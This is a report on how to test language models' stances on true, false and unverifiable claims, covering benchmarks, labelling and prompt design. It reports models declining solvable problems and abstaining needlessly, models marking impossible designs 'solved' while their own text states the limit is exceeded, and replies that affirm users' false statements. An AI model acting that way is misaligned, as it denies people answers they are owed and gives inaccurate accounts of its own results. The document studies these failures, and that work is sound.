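# Three-way scoring of factual answers from language models: accept, reject or cannot determine

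## What a three-way test measures

A three-way stance test measures how a language model treats statements of fact. The tester gives the model a series of claims, some true, some false, and some that the available evidence does not settle. For each claim, the tester records whether the model accepts it, rejects it, or replies that it cannot determine whether it is true. The tester then scores the model by comparing these stances with the correct labels. Researchers use this scheme, or something close to it, on chatbots that answer fact-checking requests on social media, models that check the work of other models, and systems that read medical records or company accounts.

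Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) built large sets of such claims, including some about cities, in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. The claim that Mâcon is in France is true, and the claim that Dharān is in Ecuador is false. The researchers label the claim that Staakess is in Marbate as neither, because they made up both names. A model should accept the first claim, reject the second and answer "cannot determine" to the third. Unverifiable claims can also be about real people. Shakespeare may well have written exactly 40 letters in 1599, but no surviving record would settle it.

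A claim is verifiable if the evidence named by the test shows that it is true or false at a stated date, and unverifiable otherwise. The evidence might be Wikipedia, a patient's file or a set of accounts. Because the label depends on the evidence as well as the claim, the claim that a patient takes aspirin can be unverifiable from one hospital's file but shown to be true by another's.

### The nine outcomes

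Three kinds of claim and three stances make nine possible outcomes, of which three are correct.

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Model answers "cannot determine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifiably true claim** | correct | false rejection | verification failure |
| **Verifiably false claim** | false acceptance | correct | verification failure |
| **Unverifiable claim** | unsupported verdict (acceptance) | unsupported verdict (rejection) | correct |

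*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) used the same diagonal of correct cells. It offered models the options "true", "false" and "unknown", and gave credit for "unknown" only when nobody could verify the statement. It reported average accuracy, which does not distinguish among the six wrong cells.

The false acceptance rate is the share of verifiably false claims in the test that the model accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of verifiably true claims that it rejects. Both terms are also used in biometrics, the technology of recognising people by face, voice or fingerprint. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, gives the international standard's definitions: the false accept rate is the share of impostor comparisons that a system wrongly declares a match, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine comparisons that it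 wrongly declares a non-match. Sometimes a scanner obtains no usable sample. According to *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), the standard keeps these failures from being hidden in the accept and reject rates. A stance test must also keep missing verdicts visible, but there a missing verdict is sometimes the right answer.

Withholding, or answering "cannot determine", is wrong when the claim is verifiable. This error is called verification failure, and it covers two cells because the claim may be true or false. It can happen even when the model has the evidence. *VeriFin* (2026), a system for checking financial claims, sometimes abstained when the source document contained the necessary values, because it had difficulty connecting them to the financial concepts in the question. At other times a model withholds because the fact was not in its training data. That answer may be honest, but it still counts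 as verification failure because the test's evidence settled the claim.

The opposite mistake is an unsupported verdict, in which the model accepts or rejects a claim although the evidence permits neither. Unsupported acceptances and rejections should be counted separately, because confirming a rumour and denying it affect the person who asked differently. An unsupported verdict may still be correct, since it lacks support only in the evidence that the test names. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested models without giving them the evidence, and does not count a verdict in that condition as a clear error because models are often right from memory.

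The published measures closest to these last two errors are in *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test on electronic health records. Its over-commitment rate is the share of cases without a warranted verdict in which the system gives one, and its over-abstention rate is the share of decidable cases in which the system gives none. The test has two answers for withholding a verdict, one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity, and allows no partial credit. A system that answers that the case is ambiguous when the data are missing therefore gets no credit for accuracy but doesn't count as over-committed.

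The nine cells don't show the model's reasons. *When Verification Fails* (2026) examined models' reasons when they checked solutions to problems. In a baseline run on 198 questions from GPQA, a collection of difficult science questions, the checker rejected 75 incorrect solutions but identified the actual error in only 19. The paper calls the other 56 rejections lucky catches. A plain stance table would count all 75 as correct rejections.

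### Names that vary between tests

These are working definitions. No published test appears to define false acceptance, false rejection and verification failure together, and other sources use these terms differently.

*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that check answers to questions about medical images, uses "false acceptance" to mean endorsing an incorrect answer, which fits the table above. The term covers more under other schemes. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for judging whether a text is consistent with its source, reduced a dataset's three labels to two by treating supported claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent. A method that accepts an unverifiable claim then makes the same error as one that accepts a refuted claim, so a false acceptance rate would include both.

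"Verification failure" is an even looser term. The title of *When Verification Fails* refers to infeasible claims that escape rejection, which is much closer to false acceptance. The phrase could just as naturally mean failing to notice that a claim is unverifiable, which this report calls an unsupported verdict. A rate's name doesn't show how it was calculated, so anyone comparing published rates has to check which cells each rate counts and which claims make up its denominator.

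### What a true/false score leaves out

A true/false test gives a model no way to show that it doesn't know the answer. It has to guess, and the guess is counted as belief or disbelief. Suppose one model knows whether 40 of 100 claims are true and guesses on the other 60. It will get about 30 of the guesses right and score about 70. Another model has a firm view on every claim and is right about 70 of them. The two models get the same score, although the second is firmly wrong about 30 claims and the first about none.

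Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the problem a more exact form. Let $\phi$ be a statement, $\neg\phi$ its denial and $K$ the knowledge that a model took in during training. The statement is true for the model if $P(\phi \mid K)$, the support for it, reaches a threshold $\zeta$. It is false for the model if $P(\neg\phi \mid K)$, the support for its denial, reaches a threshold $\xi$. If both fall short, it is neither. Many methods for detecting truth in a model's internal activity instead assume that

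$$P(\phi \mid K) = 1 - P(\neg\phi \mid K),$$

which turns any lack of support for a statement into support for its denial. If the model has never met a town, the claim that the town is in Ecuador gets little support, and the assumption converts this into strong support for the claim that it is not. One caution is due before carrying the definition over to a stance test: $K$ is the model's own knowledge, whereas the test's labels rest on outside evidence. A statement can be "neither" for the model and still be verifiable.

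The same researchers also put their claims to the models as multiple-choice questions, and some of the results look like those of a true/false test even though a third answer was available. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B never chose "neither" for the city claims. It called 82% of the claims about invented cities false and 18% true. "False" is arguably a defensible reply, since a city that does not exist is certainly not in Marbate, so the builders of a test have to decide beforehand whether to count it as correct.

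Results from two other models show why the table needs all three rows. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 answered "neither" to 90% of the invented-city claims, against 71% for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, so Mistral did better on that row. But Mistral also answered "neither" to half of the false claims about real cities and rejected only 9% of them, while Qwen rejected 98%. (Most of Mistral's remaining answers went into a separate "abstain" column.) Mistral's good result on the invented cities therefore came at least partly from a general tendency to withhold judgment. All the models tested were small open ones, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, so these percentages are weak evidence about larger systems.

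The loss also occurs when people score text that a model has written. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited 20,092 claims from an encyclopedia that language models write from memory, branching outwards from its starting topics. As the articles moved further from those topics, the share of claims found true fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, while the share found false stayed under 2%. Nearly all of the decline came from claims that the auditors could not verify. A score of "supported or not" would show unsupported claims rising from 6% to 44%, and most readers would take that for a rise in falsehood. The paper concludes that false claims do not become more common further from the starting topics, which seems too strong, because some of the claims that could not be verified may be false.

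### Where the third label came from

The third label predates modern chatbots. The Fake News Challenge of 2017 classified a news article's stance towards a claim: the article could support the claim, refute it, report it neutrally or be unrelated to it. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) instead judged claims against a body of evidence. Its annotators wrote 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and labelled each as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, the last for claims that Wikipedia could not settle. The test set held 3,333 claims of each kind, so blind guessing would score about a third.

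Thorne and colleagues also anticipated that a system could label a claim correctly by luck. For supported and refuted claims, they therefore required the system to return the right sentences from Wikipedia along with the right label. Their best system labelled 50.91% of claims correctly without this requirement and 31.87% with it.

Later work often merged the three labels into two, as *TRUE* did. *FaaF* (Katranidis and Barany, 2024) merged the models' answers instead. Language models checked 281 facts against passages of uneven quality, and in some runs they could also answer "not clear from the given passage". The software then converted that answer to "false", so the score did not separate contradicted facts from unclear ones. On passages written without a source, GPT-4 Turbo's error rate fell from 22.4% to 17.7% with the extra option, and Claude 3 Opus's fell from 15.3% to 14.5%, but GPT-3.5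 Turbo's rose from 23.1% to 25.9%. Katranidis and Barany's explanation is that contradiction and lack of evidence are different reasons to reject a claim, and that more capable models do better with a separate answer for each. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the largest change amounts to about 13 facts, and GPT-4 Turbo's gain vanished when the models also had to quote a supporting passage.

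Recent papers still use a third label. *FactBench* (2024) sorts the statements in a model's answers into supported, unsupported and undecidable. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) starts from a true/false decision on medical questions and adds "unknown" so that the model can abstain. Some schemes use more than three labels. *Fact-check?* (2026) sorts the chatbot Grok's replies to users' fact-check requests into true, false, mixed and declined.

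Question answering arrived at a third outcome independently. The model is given no claim to judge, so it can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or not attempt an answer. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about dated events and tracked refusals separately. For events past a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds no events, refusal rates ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither model had the facts, but Gemma still attempted most of the questions. In its review of earlier work, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reports that large models tend to answer incorrectly when the supplied context is insufficient, while small ones abstain or err even when it is sufficient.

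A test can reward abstention without measuring whether a model abstains needlessly. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a correct abstention as a correct answer, and one of its tests consists of 100 questions on which the model should always abstain. Accuracy on that test equals the abstention rate, as the paper acknowledges, so a program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would get full marks. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on 10% of answerable questions, an error that the 100-question test could not detect.

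### Three invented models

The aggregate error rate is the number of wrong stances divided by the total number of claims of all kinds. As *Verification Mirage* points out, a high rate does not show how a checker fails. In that study, the odds of an error were about 56 times higher when the answer under review was incorrect, so the errors were overwhelmingly false acceptances.

The two tables below illustrate the point with made-up figures for three invented models, A, B and C. Each model judges 100 true, 100 false and 100 unverifiable claims. In the first table, each cell gives the number of claims that the model accepts, rejects and answers with "cannot determine", in that order.

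| Invented model | 100 true claims | 100 false claims | 100 unverifiable claims | Wrong stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 4 / 6 | 20 / 70 / 10 | 25 / 15 / 60 | 80 of 300 |
| B | 60 / 25 / 15 | 2 / 88 / 10 | 2 / 26 / 72 | 80 of 300 |
| C | 62 / 1 / 37 | 3 / 60 / 37 | 1 / 1 / 98 | 80 of 300 |

Each model has an aggregate error rate of 26.7%. Sorted by type, the same 80 errors look like this:

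| Invented model | False acceptance | False rejection | Verification failure | Unsupported acceptance | Unsupported rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 25 | 25 | 2 | 26 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 74 | 1 | 1 |

Model A accepts claims too readily. It correctly accepts 90 true claims and seldom rejects a true one, but 45 of the 135 claims it accepts are false or unverifiable. A user who asks it about a rumour has a fair chance of being told that the rumour is true.

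Model B tends to reject claims. It accepts only two false claims, so its acceptance is good evidence that a claim is true. Its rejections are less reliable, because 51 of the 139 are of true or unverifiable claims. B would be likely to reject a correct but surprising fact.

Model C answers "cannot determine" to 172 of the 300 claims, including more than a third of those that the evidence settles. It gives a verdict on the other 128 and is wrong on only six. But it also has 74 verification failures, each of which leaves the user to look up something that the evidence could have answered.

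If we score the same results in two categories, treating "cannot determine" as a rejection and unverifiable claims as false, B rejects 40 true claims and accepts 4 claims counted as false. C rejects 38 and accepts 4. The two models score almost the same, although B denied 25 true claims outright and C denied one.

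## Building and labelling the claims

The 300 claims in the invented example were already labelled. In a real test, somebody has to write the claims and work out the right stance on each, and any mistake at this stage will look like a mistake by the model.

### Evidence and a date

The tester first chooses a body of evidence and a cutoff date for it. For *FEVER*, Thorne and colleagues used the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages as they stood in June 2017. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used three databases, of cities, medicines and English words. For *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) took 4,568 claims that people had actually made from the articles of 50 fact-checking organisations. Their annotators could cite only web pages from before the date of the claim, because an article from March can make a claim from January look easier to judge than it was. The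 search engine estimated some publication dates, so this cutoff is only approximate.

Whether a claim is verifiable depends on what the tester counts as evidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which any map shows to be false. But if the tester restricts the model to a document about something else, the model should withhold a verdict. The model also has no grounds for a verdict from memory if its training data never mentioned Bissau, or if a claim concerns events after its knowledge cutoff. Public sources such as maps are a sensible standard for an assistant that can search the web, the supplied document for a system that reads files, and the training data for a study of the facts a model retains from training. The last standard is the hardest to apply, because outsiders seldom know what a model's training data contained.

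A claim's label also depends on which sources the auditors can consult. The auditors took ten claims from an *LLMPEDIA* article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of them and did not settle the other six. When the auditors checked a selected list of other websites, they found support for five of those six.

### Writing true and false claims

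*FEVER*'s annotators wrote claims that each contained a single fact, then altered them in six ways: rewording them, negating them, replacing a person or thing with a similar or a dissimilar one, and making them more general or more specific. Some alterations kept a claim true, some made it false, and others made it impossible to confirm or refute from Wikipedia. In a separate round, annotators labelled the claims, knowing the page but not the original sentence each came from.

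In trials, most annotators found it hard to negate a claim except by adding "not", and the finished claims still reflect this difficulty. *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) cites an earlier finding that negated claims in *FEVER* are so often refuted that a system reading only the claim can do as well as one that also reads the evidence.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoided this with fixed templates. They paired each city with a right country and a wrong one, and wrote claims with both "is" and "is not". Among the negated city claims, 1,376 are true and 1,374 are false, so the word "not" gives nothing away. Their three datasets contain 22,655 claims, counting both forms:

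| Dataset | True | False | Neither | A "neither" claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medicines | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Words | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

The labels for real cities look reliable, but the medical ones are less so. A false medical claim pairs a drug with a disease missing from its list of uses. The researchers compiled that list from only the first sentence of the database's description, and kept a disease only if two text-recognition programs both marked it as one. A real use of the drug can therefore be missing from the list and appear in a claim labelled false. The researchers excluded any disease whose name shared a word with a listed one, which should prevent some of these errors but not all.

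### Claims that the evidence leaves open

The third row of the test can hold quite different kinds of claim, and the label has a different weak point in each.

| Kind of unverifiable claim | Example | Weak point of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | Staakess is in Marbate. | "False" is a defensible answer. |
| Undocumented fact | Shakespeare wrote exactly 40 letters in 1599. | The tester may have missed a record. |
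| Future event | It will snow in Paris on 1 January 2030. | The label expires on a known day. |
| Insufficient supplied evidence | Shakira is Canadian, judged from a sentence calling her Colombian. | Background knowledge may seem to settle it. |
| Conflicting evidence | A general was born in 1764, according to one of two parish records that disagree. | One source may deserve more trust. |

Finding such claims requires a search for evidence, because a claim's wording can show only whether evidence could bear on it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a prompt that judges wording, counting a claim as verifiable if it is specific, objective and about the past or present. The prompt is useful for screening out opinions and sentences such as "the war ended early", which doesn't say which war, but the claim about Shakespeare's letters passes every one of its checks.

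Researchers often prefer invented entities because, as *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, nobody can establish whether an obscure but real town was in a model's training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated their names with a Markov chain, a program that learns how often one group of letters follows another in real names, then strings groups together at random to make new names. Of 500 generated city names, a check against the GeoNames database removed 190, and a web search removed 91 more that matched or nearly matched a real city. Each of the remaining 219 names was used in four affirmative claims, so the resulting 876 claims are not independent tests.

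*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) could check its invented names more directly, because it studied Pythia, a family of models trained only on The Pile, a public collection of text. For each type of fact, the researchers looked up 1,000 names, half of them invented. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the main part of the collection, and the median invented name appeared between zero and two times. So even a carefully invented name sometimes occurs in the training text, perhaps as a typing error or a username.

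An invented entity also has to look ordinary, or it can be identified by its form. *PhantomBench* (2026) builds plausible names and technical terms from pieces of real ones, and removes any that appear in a web-scale body of text. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs questions about real and fictional entities, and checks that each pair differs only in the name. Without such matching, a model could get the third row right just from its claims' odder subjects or different sentence structure.

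Dropping items that the model gets wrong would spoil a stance test, because those are the errors the test is supposed to count. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which studies how to change a model's beliefs, dropped five of its 156 candidate entities, four of them made-up names, because Llama-3.3-70B could not tell correctly whether they were real. This is reasonable for an experiment that needs the model's initial judgments to be correct.

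### Is it wrong to reject an invented city?

A tester could reasonably mark a rejection of the Staakess claim as correct, since the city does not exist. The tester has evidence for this, because neither a database search nor a web search found the city.

The argument against labelling claims about invented things as false is that a model cannot distinguish an invented city from a small real one if the name did not appear in its training data. It may reject the claim only because the name is unfamiliar, and the same habit would lead it to reject true claims about obscure towns. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept this argument and treat their invented names as stand-ins for things that a model could not have learned.

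The two sides also differ on whether "Staakess is in Marbate" asserts that Staakess exists, which makes the sentence false, or takes the city's existence for granted, which arguably makes it neither true nor false. The negated claims help show which reading a model follows. If the original is false, then "Staakess is not in Marbate" is true, and a consistent model will reject the first and accept the second. If a model answers "false" to both, that answer alone doesn't show whether it is rejecting the name itself or rejects anything it does not recognise.

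Accepting the affirmative claim is wrong on every reading, so acceptances of claims without a "not" can safely be counted as errors. A rejection of a claim about an invented entity is harder to score, because it can be defended on the grounds that the entity does not exist. It is probably best to report these rejections in a separate column and to fill most of the third row with claims about real people and places, such as the one about Shakespeare's letters, where that defence is unavailable.

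### A separate signal inside the models

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wanted the third class for a study of what happens inside a model. Their definition of true, false and neither has a small flaw. It lets the thresholds $\zeta$ (for a statement) and $\xi$ (for its denial) each take any value above 0 and up to 1, so a statement can be both true and false. This would happen if both thresholds were 0.4 and the statement and its denial each had support of 0.5. Requiring $\zeta + \xi > 1$ prevents this when the two supports add up to at most 1. The definition then puts an evenly balanced conflict of evidence in the same class as total ignorance.

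The researchers looked for the three classes with probes, simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes for each word of a statement. Each of three probes separated one class (true, false or "neither") from the other two. Across 16 models, probes trained on all three classes performed better than probes trained only on true and false statements. The two-class probes often confidently classified claims about invented entities as true or false, even with an added rule that let them abstain.

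The probes did not learn opposite directions for "true" and "false". The researchers' own probe scored 1.93 on a measure that equals 1 when two directions lie along a single line and 2 when they are fully independent. They conclude that models encode a third signal, distinct from truth and falsehood.

The experiments show that the models' internal values distinguish the "neither" claims from the others, but it is less clear that this reflects a lack of evidence. Every "neither" claim contains invented names, so a probe that detected unfamiliar names would do just as well. The probe also worked on datasets it was not trained on, but the same name generator produced the "neither" claims in all three datasets, so this does not remove the doubt. The researchers call for tests with more natural examples. They also altered the models' internal values to see whether the outputs would change, but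 only along the "true" direction, so there is no such causal evidence for the "neither" signal.

Fictional cities offer one way to separate the two explanations. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) adds claims about cities from novels, films and games. The names of these cities may well be familiar to a model. The third signal should therefore also appear for these claims if it marks a lack of real-world truth, but fade if it marks unfamiliarity.

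### How *FEVER* and *AVeriTeC* label the same problem

*FEVER* applies its third label, NotEnoughInfo, strictly. The sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators not to use their own knowledge of the world, so a model that rejects the claim has given an unsupported verdict, even though most people would reject it too. The rule is hard to apply evenly. The same paper treats a sentence calling Kauai a Hawaiian island as enough to refute the claim that Kauai is Fiji's largest island, though that inference also takes a little knowledge of the world.

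Schlichtkrull and colleagues let annotators infer more. If a claim says that half of a group had received a vaccine by 1 February, and records show 33% on 31 January, an annotator may reason that such a jump in one day is unlikely. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also add a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", to supported, refuted and not enough evidence.

The fourth label covers claims on which sources disagree about what happened, and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. A three-way test can count the first kind as unverifiable, but not the second, because the evidence settles the literal claim and a model that accepts it has made no factual error. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) told its evaluators to use the label when a claim had both supporting and refuting evidence, which describes only the first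 kind. Reusing *AVeriTeC* for three-way scoring would therefore require sorting these claims by hand. They make up 6.3% of the 1,000 claims in the test set, compared with 6.2% labelled as having not enough evidence.

*AVeriTeC* excludes claims about the future, personal opinions, and any claim on which two annotators still disagreed after a second round of collecting evidence. Removing the disputed claims makes the remaining labels more dependable, but the set probably contains fewer borderline claims than fact-checkers meet in practice.

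### What happens as outside evidence thins

The *LLMPEDIA* audits show how much the labels depend on the reference. The share of unverifiable claims rose as Wikipedia's coverage shrank. Wikipedia had a page for 184 of 200 sampled subjects two steps from the start, but for only 102 of 200 at six steps.

*LLMPEDIA* calculates its rates only for subjects that have a Wikipedia page. At six steps, 43% of the claims about those 102 subjects were unverifiable. The figure would be about 71% if every claim about the other 98 subjects also counted as unverifiable against Wikipedia. Other websites improved coverage, but among subjects with no Wikipedia page for which the auditors found usable web evidence, 41.8% of claims were still unverifiable, while 57.6% were true and 0.6% false.

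The false share looks low partly because it is a share of all claims, including those that could not be settled using Wikipedia. Among the claims that could be settled, the false share rose from 1.3% at two steps to 3.5% at six. The six-step figure is still low and rests on perhaps ten false claims, but the rise doesn't support the view that the rate of false claims stays constant.

The labels also came from a judge model, GPT-4.1-nano. A human annotator reviewed 99 of its Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind, and judged 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 unverifiable. At least nine of the 33 "refuted" verdicts were therefore wrong. Errors among the unverifiable claims could matter more because there are so many of these claims. If one in 20 of the unverifiable claims at six steps were really false, the false share of all claims would rise from 1% to about 3%.

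### Errors in the labels

Human labels have errors too. When five annotators each labelled 7,506 of the *FEVER* claims, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When 100 *AVeriTeC* claims were annotated again, the kappa was 0.50. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give 0.619 as their main figure, from a variant of kappa that they consider better suited to unequal classes. Real claims with open-web evidence, as in *AVeriTeC*, seem harder to label than claims written from Wikipedia, as in *FEVER*.

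"Not enough information" is the label most vulnerable to missed evidence, since a single overlooked sentence can make it wrong. *FEVER*'s annotators were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim, and they found about 72% of the evidence that experts without a time limit found. Most of the missed sentences probably didn't affect the labels, because one good sentence is enough to support a claim. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples and found only four labels that were wrong by their own guidelines.

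A later audit of other datasets found more labelling errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) took 1,749 examples from 14 collections, each asking whether a document supports a statement. A language model first removed statements that were unclear on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", which made up about 42% of the original material. Four models then judged the remaining examples. Where at least one disagreed with the human label, three judge models examined the disagreeing model's reasoning, and the researchers read the 344 cases that passed. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). These are minimum figures, because the researchers did not review examples where all four models agreed with the human label.

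Most of the ambiguity came from incomplete context or from wording with more than one meaning. In one example, the statement mentioned the Red Devils and the document mentioned United. Readers may disagree about whether the document supports the statement, depending on whether they know that both names refer to Manchester United.

After the corrections, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact verification, fell from second to fifth among nine systems. The corrections began with cases where large general models disagreed with the labels, which may favour other models that reason in similar ways. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking to reduce this bias. Their examples have only two labels, one of which covers both contradicted and unsupported statements, so the audit doesn't show how often an "unverifiable" label is wrong.

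Labelling errors on this scale limit what a stance test can detect. The invented model C accepted three of 100 claims labelled false. If about seven of those labels were wrong, all three acceptances could be correct, and the test couldn't show that C was worse than a model that accepted none.

### Contamination and expiry

A label can also become wrong after publication. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote new claims partly because models may already have seen older tests in training. They then put their datasets online, as is good practice, so the sentence placing Staakess in Marbate is now on the web. A model trained next year may have read it and could therefore have learned the name. *PhantomBench* addresses this with a repeatable procedure, so testers can generate new names whenever the old ones have spread.

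Real claims are harder to replace. Schlichtkrull and colleagues split their data by date so that a model with an early enough knowledge cutoff could not have read about the test claims. The newest of those claims are from December 2021. Any model trained on later text may have seen the fact-checkers' verdicts, so the split now rules out prior exposure only in comparisons with old models.

A claim's label can go out of date even if no model has ever seen the claim. The *LLMPEDIA* audits compared claims with Wikipedia and the web between January and March 2026, and a claim that was unverifiable then may since have gained a source. True claims about office-holders or populations also go out of date. Writing the date into the claim solves most of this problem for true and false claims, but for an unverifiable claim the tester has to repeat the search.

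### What a missing kind of claim rewards

The test includes each kind of claim to catch a habit that would otherwise be mistaken for knowledge. If every claim were false, a program that always prints "reject" would score 100% and beat all three invented models. The best of them, B, rejects 88 of its 100 false claims. Leaving out just one kind of claim is less obviously harmful, but it still leaves an easy way to score well.

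| Claims in the test | An easy strategy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| False only | Always reject | 100% |
| True only | Always accept | 100% |
| Unverifiable only | Always withhold | 100% |
| True and invented-entity claims | Accept familiar names, withhold on the rest | Up to 100% |
| False and invented-entity claims | Reject familiar names, withhold on the rest | Up to 100% |
| True and false, in equal numbers | Never withhold, and guess when unsure | At least 50% on average |
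| All three, in equal numbers | Any constant answer | 33.3% |

The two rows with invented entities are the most likely to mislead a tester, because a model could get full marks there by recognising names without knowing any facts about them. With only true and false claims, the model has to know some facts to score above half, but it never gains by withholding judgement.

Published tests seldom have equal numbers of claims for each label, so it helps to work out what a constant answer would score before reading any result. *FEVER*'s test set is balanced, but always answering "supported" would be right for 55% of its training claims. Always answering "refuted" would be right for 62% of *AVeriTeC*'s test set, because journalists mostly check claims that look false. On Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's datasets, the best constant answer scores 38% for cities, 41% for words and 43% for medicines. A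 model that scored 60% would do much better than a constant answer on any of those three datasets, but slightly worse than a constant answer on *AVeriTeC*.

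## Reading a stance from an answer

Once the claims have reliable labels, the tester has to determine the model's stance on each one. Testers usually make the model pick a label, let it answer freely and classify the text afterwards, or ask separately whether it can support the claim and whether it can refute it. The classifier is either a person or a judge model, a language model that assigns a stance to another model's answer.

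| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced label | The claim and a list of permitted answers | One label | The label can change with the instructions or contradict the model's own explanation. |
| Free text, then coding | The claim inside an ordinary request | Prose, which a coder turns into a stance | The reply may be mixed, vague or silent about the claim, and coders make mistakes. |
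| Two questions | The claim twice, with a request to verify it and a request to refute it | A pair of yes/no answers | The model may answer yes to both. |

### Forced labels

Software can read a forced label without interpretation, but a model can give different labels for the same fact depending on what else the prompt asks for.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems, some of them physically impossible. In the impossible ones, a steel beam carried more than its collapse load or a disk spun faster than its burst speed. The prompt asked for several quantities and a single status, "solved" or "cannot solve". An impossible problem is much like a verifiably false claim, since a model that reports "solved" has accepted that the beam can carry the load.

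Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beams, and some of the loads it accepted were 10 to 30% too high. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, because the model's median error was at most 0.014% when the researchers asked only for the collapse load.

A later test used 40 new impossible designs, half beams and half disks. When asked only whether the load or speed was feasible, Opus 5 rejected all 40, and it wrongly rejected none of 40 possible designs. When asked for a full answer, it accepted 21 of the 40 impossible designs. All 21 replies had the status "solved", so software that reads only the status would record them as plain acceptances. But in ten of them Opus 5 stated that the load or speed was over the limit, and in five more it gave a limit lower than the load or speed in the problem.

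Changing the answer format helped on some problems and not on others. On the original 20 impossible beams, Opus 5 rejected 3 under the ordinary instruction, 10 when told to decline if any quantity had no valid value, and 14 when the answer format had a separate status for each quantity. On the 40 new designs, it rejected 20 with separate statuses and 19 with the reworded instruction. The separate statuses led it to reject four more beams but three fewer disks. A tester should therefore ask about the claim alone where possible, and publish the exact prompt.

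A single label can also combine rejecting with withholding. Yang and Wang's "cannot solve" covered both problems that the model judged impossible and problems that it could not work out. GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, declined 10 to 13 of 20 possible disks whenever it had to give a full answer. Some replies cited difficulty, which resembles withholding, and others asserted a wrong limit, which resembles false rejection.

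### When the model answers a different question

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, used prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" with the options yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, whether or not X is true, because the user has just stated the belief. If X is "Bissau is in Congo", a model that answers "no" gets the user's belief wrong, even though it would be right to reject X itself. The study's accuracy figures therefore do not measure rates of false acceptance or false rejection.

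One study tested ten open-weight models on 1,000 statements, half of them false, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. Accuracy was 50 percentage points higher on true statements than on false ones with "I vaguely remember" and 28 points higher with "I believe", but 14 points lower with "I seriously doubt".

Nguyen and Salim attribute the gap to models checking whether the statement was true when the question was about the user. The negative figure fits this explanation. A model that checks the facts will agree with a user who doubts a false statement, but object when the user doubts a true one.

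The best evidence comes from a study that changed the instructions in the prompt. Average accuracy on false statements was 48.3% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". It rose to 80.7% when the prompt forbade fact-checking and fell to 37.2% when the prompt required it. The study did not test closed frontier models, so the size of the effect in those is unknown.

In a stance test, the model may respond to the user's belief instead of judging the claim. The simplest precaution is to present the claim without "I think" or "I remember" and ask whether it is true, false or impossible to determine from the named evidence. A tester who wants to know how a user's phrasing affects the stance needs separate results for each phrasing.

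### Free text

People seldom ask a chatbot to label a statement, so a forced choice shows little about the answers they would normally read. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements taken from a multiple-choice exam, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a supposed student asked for search terms on the subject, or a supposed professor asked for academic papers, and the request included the false statement.

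Across the student and professor requests, 65.3% of replies pushed back in some way. But 29.4% of all replies mixed pushback with affirmation, and 60.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies did. The mixed replies tended to affirm first. Typically, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back called the statement false outright. The pushback was also easy to miss because it took up two or three lines in replies that averaged 46.7 lines.

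The researchers labelled phrases rather than whole replies, using four classes: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise and confirmation. This preserves detail that a single label would lose, but the classes do not correspond one-to-one with stances. Indirect pushback includes both "the accurate answer is actually...", which rejects the claim, and "is contested", which is closer to "cannot determine". Praise does not indicate a stance, because a false idea can be interesting. The annotators also ignored contradictions that only an expert would notice, so 65.3% may understate how often the replies conflicted with the false statement.

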